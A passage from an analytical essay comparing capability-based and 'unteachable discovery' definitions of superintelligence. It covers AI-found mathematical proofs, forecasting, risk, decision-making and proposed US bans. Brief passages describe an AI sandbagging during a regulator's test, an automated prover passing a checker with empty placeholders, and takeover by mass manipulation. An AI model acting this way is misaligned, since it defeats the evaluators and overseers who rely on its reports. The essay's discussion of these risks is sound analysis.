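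If a proof is hard to follow only because it is new, experts should gradually explain more of it even if nobody rewrites it. If it is badly written, a good rewrite should help quickly. If it is beyond human understanding, readers with different teachers and different versions of the proof should keep getting stuck at the same point. In that case, machines should also be able to apply the proof's idea elsewhere, since otherwise the obstacle might be a brute fact that no mind could explain.

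The Komlós conjecture gives the clearest evidence so far. It concerns lists of arrows, each of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions. We may reverse as many arrows as we like before adding them up. According to the conjecture, we can always choose the reversals so that every coordinate of the total stays within a fixed distance of zero, and the same distance works for all lists and all dimensions. For example, the arrows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) add up to (2.2, 0), but reversing the last two gives (−0.2, 0).

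*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) reports that the first proof of the conjecture, found by an AI system, was quite technical and used heavy machinery. Within thirty days, mathematicians had shown that much of the machinery was unnecessary, Karingula and Lovett had found an elementary proof, and others had written expositions of two further approaches.

Hollom's version of the elementary proof starts with a cloud of probability spread through a box, with its average at zero. It then shifts the average by one arrow at a time, forwards or backwards. For example, moving a fifth of the cloud by five times an arrow's length shifts the average by one arrow. The final average is the total of the arrows, and it must be inside the box if the cloud is. The hard part is ensuring that enough of the cloud can always move, which the proof does by first setting parts of the cloud aside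 in extra copies of the space.

Hollom's simpler proof gives a weaker bound. It keeps all coordinates to about 31 or less, while the first proof kept them to about 7.5 or less. Understanding the simpler proof is also not the same as understanding the AI's original argument. But the understanding definition depends on whether people can learn why a *result* holds, and any correct explanation will do. If Moshkovitz is right that a more natural code could be used to prove the Unique Games theorem, people might understand the theorem without mastering the alien code.

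Bad writing is also part of why the larger proofs are hard to understand. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) reports that many AI proofs are too big for people to digest. But the Riemann proof shrank by more than 99% in five days, so its original length was a poor measure of how hard its ideas were.

There is less evidence that any of these proofs is beyond human understanding. Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 families, which commonly used established methods in new settings. Xie also extended one manuscript's lemma about three-layer circuits to circuits with any fixed number of layers. Applying an idea to a new case is one sign of understanding, although AI had done much of the reading.

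These proofs may still contain a small core that nobody can learn. People remove the padding first when they rewrite a proof, and the proofs they simplify within a month are likely to be the easiest ones. But eight weeks spent on a badly written paper hardly counts as one serious attempt to teach it, let alone the ten independent failures in the earlier example.

#### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. In the 1990s, another team reduced the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer to check them.

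Students can learn Appel and Haken's strategy, even though nobody wants to check all the cases by hand. There may be no deeper reason why each case works. With the Unique Games proof, the machine produced the strategy as well, and people have to recover it from the details.

### Whether AI explanations help

AI can make these proofs easier to read. Astra found statements that Moshkovitz needed, and Claude gave Fortnow a better-written paper. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. AI can also help readers find mistakes. Torres reports that, within hours, people using AI models found problems in a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

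It is harder to tell how much anyone has learned, but researchers could test this with an experiment modelled on the one with AlphaZero. They could give one group of specialists the original paper and another an AI-written course, then ask both groups, without the AI, to adapt the proof to a slightly different problem and to say where the argument would fail.

Hexagon, a new website for mathematics papers, already asks contributors to say how much of an AI-written text they understand, according to Quanta Magazine. Their answers could provide a useful record of which proofs people come to understand over time, though they are self-assessments.

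### What mathematicians want from a proof

The mathematician David Bessis argues that mathematics produces understanding rather than theorems. If so, a checked proof that nobody understands is unfinished work. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos about mathematics, describes a similar view as widespread. He says that proofs have served as a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses its value when machines can produce proofs without that understanding.

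At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao urged mathematicians to think about the field's goals and values and not only about how good AI will become (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). In September he said, "We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians". That makes sense if explaining proofs is now the slow part, even though machines are solving the famous problems. Yates (2026) likewise suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may no longer be much of a bottleneck.

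But theorems are worth something even before anyone understands their proofs. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those conclusions now hold, whether or not anybody can follow the 76,000 lines. Bessis's view is more convincing as an account of why people do mathematics than of everything they get from it.

Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", just as mathematicians have traditionally received credit for proving open problems. If universities did this, more good teachers would spend years on the hardest AI proofs. If they still couldn't explain a proof, that would be much better evidence that people can't understand it than anything available now.

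## What each definition would be useful for

Good teachers might need decades to establish that nobody can understand a proof. People who forecast AI progress, assess its dangers or write laws about it usually have to decide much sooner.

### Forecasting

Most forecasts already use something close to the capability definition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can also do anything a person can do from a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. According to Lockwood, whose website collects such predictions, Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely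 arrive in 2026 or 2027. By December 2026, AI could clearly prove unsolved theorems, but whether it could write extremely good novels was still debatable.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from measurements of ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). Forecasters have no such trend for the understanding definition, because nobody has confirmed an unteachable discovery.

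Suppose two forecasters bet on whether a superintelligence will exist by 2030. Under the capability definition, they can compare how machines and people perform in 2030, though they might argue about a few tasks. Under the understanding definition, the bet could stay open for decades if a machine published a theorem in 2029 that nobody had managed to learn. If somebody learned it in 2041, the machine's other discoveries could still qualify.

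They could bet instead on whether anyone will pass an exam on the theorem within three years. That would settle the bet by 2032 and would usefully measure how far people lag behind the machines. But a longer lag wouldn't necessarily mean the discoveries were getting closer to unteachable, because there might just be more of them, or fewer people trying to learn them.

### Assessing danger

A patient teacher could probably have explained a nuclear bomb to an able student in 16th-century Britain. The teacher would start with atoms, explain that splitting certain heavy ones releases particles that split others, and work up to why enough of the right kind of uranium explodes. Britain would still lose a war against the modern United States, because its scholars would need years to learn the physics and even then would have no aircraft and no way to enrich uranium.

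By the same reasoning, a machine could defeat humanity using only inventions that people could have understood. Some people conclude that the risk doesn't depend on whether an AI could think a thought that no human could grasp in a billion years, since a large enough lead in ability is dangerous either way. The question may still interest philosophers.

*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar view of the word "intelligence". It points out that people caught in a forest fire burn whether or not they understand the chemistry. The book therefore uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever goes on inside the machine. An AI that did research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have enormous effects even if everyone agreed it wasn't "truly"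 intelligent.

The war example assumes a very large gap in ability, though. The United States is more than four centuries ahead, and a machine would have to build up a comparable lead before anyone noticed and stopped it. If the machine were only ten years ahead, people who understood its inventions might be able to copy or defend against them in time.

One answer to the argument is that the limits of human understanding affect *how* people would lose to a machine. If people can follow all of the machine's best strategies, it seems more likely to outcompete them gradually, perhaps by running more and more of the economy. If some strategies are beyond human understanding, a takeover might happen suddenly and in a way nobody could make sense of. For example, a machine might produce a political outcome by manipulating thousands of people at once, using messages that each look unimportant.

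This answer confuses how quickly people would lose to a machine with whether they could learn its methods. A nuclear attack is sudden but easy to explain, and a machine could take control of an economy over thirty years by methods that no economist ever understood. How quickly people lose probably depends more on the machine's lead than on whether its methods could be taught to them.

Teachability matters more if people get a warning. Suppose a machine takes over a power grid and engineers manage to switch the machine off. If its method is teachable, they can study what happened and protect other grids. Otherwise, they can disconnect the grids or ask another machine for help, but they can't design a specific defence themselves. The understanding definition is therefore somewhat relevant to danger, but someone who waited for an unteachable discovery before worrying would ignore most of the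 ways a machine could do harm.

### Judging a machine's advice

The understanding definition seems better suited to deciding when people can no longer evaluate a machine's work. Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that this problem has already begun, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Institutions in areas such as military logistics, finance and critical infrastructure are starting to hand over judgement to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine. If a system is right often enough, the institution comes to depend on it, but somebody still has to be able to ask what evidence the system left out, how it might fail and whether it answered the right question.

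None of this requires an unteachable discovery. Suppose that at noon an AI tells a dam's manager to open the gates before midnight, which will flood several farms. The manager could understand the reasons after six months of study, but with only twelve hours to decide, that helps no more than if the reasons were beyond all human understanding.

The same can happen to a whole field. Suppose machines produce 500 important results a year, each result takes a specialist six months to learn, and the field has 100 specialists who spend all their time learning them. Together they can learn at most 200 results a year, and only if no two of them study the same one. After five years, there are at least 1,500 results that nobody understands, although every one is teachable.

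Park also worries about the number of specialists. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30% reduction. If the field in the example shrank to 70 specialists, they could learn only 140 results a year, and people would fall behind faster even if the machines didn't improve.

Experts can understand a result quickly when they are prepared for it. On the day in May that OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and explained it in terms other mathematicians could follow. By contrast, experts were still struggling with the Unique Games proof eight weeks after its release.

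#### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes judge advice without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did. A weather service can compare an AI's forecasts with the weather. Judging by results works much less well for the dam, where the manager gets one decision and may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

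Park's remedy is to require AI systems to state, in a form that a computer can check, the claims that a decision depends on. A program might then confirm that, if the rainfall forecast and the river model are right, the dam will overflow by 3 a.m. The manager wouldn't have to trust the AI's arithmetic, but somebody would still have to judge the forecast and the model.

Park acknowledges that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. When one team had an automated system translate the unit-distance disproof into Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team finished a translation by assuming two deep theorems. A reader needs some knowledge of number theory to see what is missing in such cases.

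People also need background knowledge to recognise what a machine has found. Researchers trained a small neural network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. When they examined how it worked, they found that it turned numbers into rotations around a circle, using a branch of mathematics called Fourier analysis. Researchers who had never studied Fourier analysis might have concluded that the network was incomprehensible.

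#### Too early to understand, or impossible

For most decisions, the threshold that matters is the point at which nobody has had time to learn the machine's reasons, which comes much earlier than the point at which nobody could be taught them. An institution whose staff have only run out of time can train more of them, pay for better explanations, or use the machine less until they catch up. If the reasons are unteachable, none of this will ever work, and the institution has to rely on checks, trust another machine, or refuse the advice.

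An institution with a backlog usually can't tell which situation it is in. Training is still the sensible first step, because only training might lead people to understand the advice. If it fails, the failure would also provide some of the evidence needed to tell the situations apart.

### Public statements and laws

In October 2025, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement they signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, now has more than 71,000 signatures. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable. An introductory paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that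 "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

This capability definition is precise enough for a petition, because people can sign without agreeing on exactly which machines it covers, but it isn't clear enough for a law that carries prison sentences.

#### Two American bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. Under their bill, an artificial superintelligence has, or could easily be modified to have, all of the following characteristics:

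- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, towards broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It might be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

In the bill, this definition matters mainly because a government testing programme would advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely and what to do about it, with nationalisation as one option. Very little else in the bill depends on the definition. Developers would have to take part in the programme if they trained a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number they can estimate before training starts, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if they refused.

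The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 relies much more heavily on the definition, because it would ban superintelligence outright. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban would cover systems that exceed human cognitive ability and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

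*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, sets a lower standard that includes systems that only match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to what most researchers call AGI, and far below DeepMind's standard for ASI. A prosecutor might argue that it covers some of today's models.

Defining superintelligence by the ability to disempower humanity ties the term directly to the danger. A machine that could overthrow a government would count, even if it was bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry and people could be taught every step of its plan. This ability is hard to test safely because nobody can let a machine try it.

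The bill would also ban systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Testers can look for such abilities one at a time, which is more practical than testing for general superiority.

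But a definition that lists specific abilities can cover too much. As Reason points out, one of the bill's six abilities is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors' press release says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both are right, the bill would ban models that people already use. That may be more than the sponsors intend, since Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

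#### Testing for unteachable discoveries

Neither bill mentions whether people could learn what a machine discovers. A law based on the understanding definition would allow the century-in-a-year machine, which would defeat the purpose of a ban for most people who want one. Such a law would also be nearly impossible to apply before a machine was in use.

Suppose a regulator had to approve each new machine and tried to test whether its discoveries were teachable. The machine would already have to have made some discoveries, so the test would come too late for a law against *developing* superintelligence. The regulator would then have to choose which discoveries to examine. If one in a thousand was unteachable, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The regulator would need a sample of nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance, and would then have to spend years trying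 to teach each of them.

The developer could also avoid the problem by not asking the machine hard questions before it is approved. Or the machine might hide during the test that it can make unteachable discoveries.

A regulator could more easily restrict how people *use* a machine's results. For example, before adopting a new lending policy, a bank might have to show that at least two employees could explain it and say when it would fail, with the AI switched off. The test would take days, and nobody would have to decide whether the machine was superintelligent. The rule would block policies that nobody had had time to learn as well as any that nobody could learn. But the bank might have to give up a better policy because its staff couldn't explain it.

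### Which might come first

Broad ability and unteachable discoveries are separate properties, so a machine can have either without the other.

| | People could learn all its discoveries | At least one discovery is unteachable |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than people in only some fields** | A chess program whose ideas grandmasters can all learn | An algebra program that proves one theorem nobody can learn |
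| **Better than people at virtually everything** | The century-in-a-year machine | A general scientist whose cure for ageing nobody can learn to explain |

One of two routes from the chess program to the general scientist is to build something like the century-in-a-year machine and keep improving it until its discoveries go beyond what people can learn. If a developer took that route, governments would face the upheaval before the general scientist existed.

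If superintelligence is defined by discoveries that no human could be taught, an algebra program could qualify by proving a theorem that no mathematician could learn. This could happen while machines were still worse than people at running a company or planning a war. Philosophers would find it remarkable, but it might have little effect on the economy, and a government that treated it as the arrival of superintelligence would be preparing for the wrong thing.

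It is hard to say which route is more likely. If Lerchner is right about systems trained mainly on human writing, broad ability should come first. A system that learns by practising in one field, as AlphaZero did, is less likely to rely on human concepts and might make an unteachable discovery before it has broad ability. Both routes assume that some discoveries are unteachable, which may be false.

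### Using two words

If one property can appear without the other, it makes sense to have a term for each. "Superintelligence" could keep its usual meaning, and people interested in the limits of human understanding could talk about "unteachable discoveries".

That phrase has the advantage of describing a discovery rather than a machine. The general scientist in the table might make ten thousand discoveries that people can learn and one that they can't. A hospital would want to know which kind a particular treatment relied on, and calling the whole machine superintelligent would not help.

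A new term would also avoid adding to the confusion from President Trump's renaming of AI. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence, Trump complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" and, according to Roll Call, said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Croxton (*'Super Intelligence'*, 2026) notes that the president was renaming AI with an existing technical term. One politician can now promise to win the race for superintelligence while another promises to ban it, and they may mean quite different machines.

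The main drawback of the phrase "unteachable discovery" is that it is clumsy and few people would notice it in a headline. Someone who thinks such discoveries are the most important thing about future AI may therefore want to use the word "superintelligence" for AI that makes them. But AI companies, too, use that word to describe ability. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), which sets out Microsoft's plans, describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. Redefining the word now would also change what tens of thousands of people seem to have asked for when they signed the 2025 statement.

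#### Moving the goalposts

A related objection is that the understanding definition lets people raise the standard for intelligence once machines meet it, as they did when machines became good at chess. They may be doing so again if a machine outperforms everyone at everything and they deny that it is superintelligent because they can understand the textbooks it writes.

People can make a definition easier to meet as well as harder. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wished everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI and was moving towards superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed and said that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". For him, an AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity. Kantrowitz suggested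 that such a machine would be superintelligent, but Hassabis said it wouldn't, because individual humans such as Einstein have done these things.

Hassabis reserves "superintelligence" for going beyond what human intelligence can do, and gives thinking in 14 dimensions as an example. This describes an ability, although it sounds like the understanding definition. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about 14-dimensional spaces without being able to picture them, so a machine that could picture them might still discover only things that people could learn.

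Whether it is unfair to change a definition depends partly on when people do it. Someone who proposes the understanding definition now, and says in advance how much time and help students would get, isn't escaping a result they dislike. A company that adopted it only after its machine had met the ordinary definition would deserve much more suspicion, especially if the change let the company avoid a ban.
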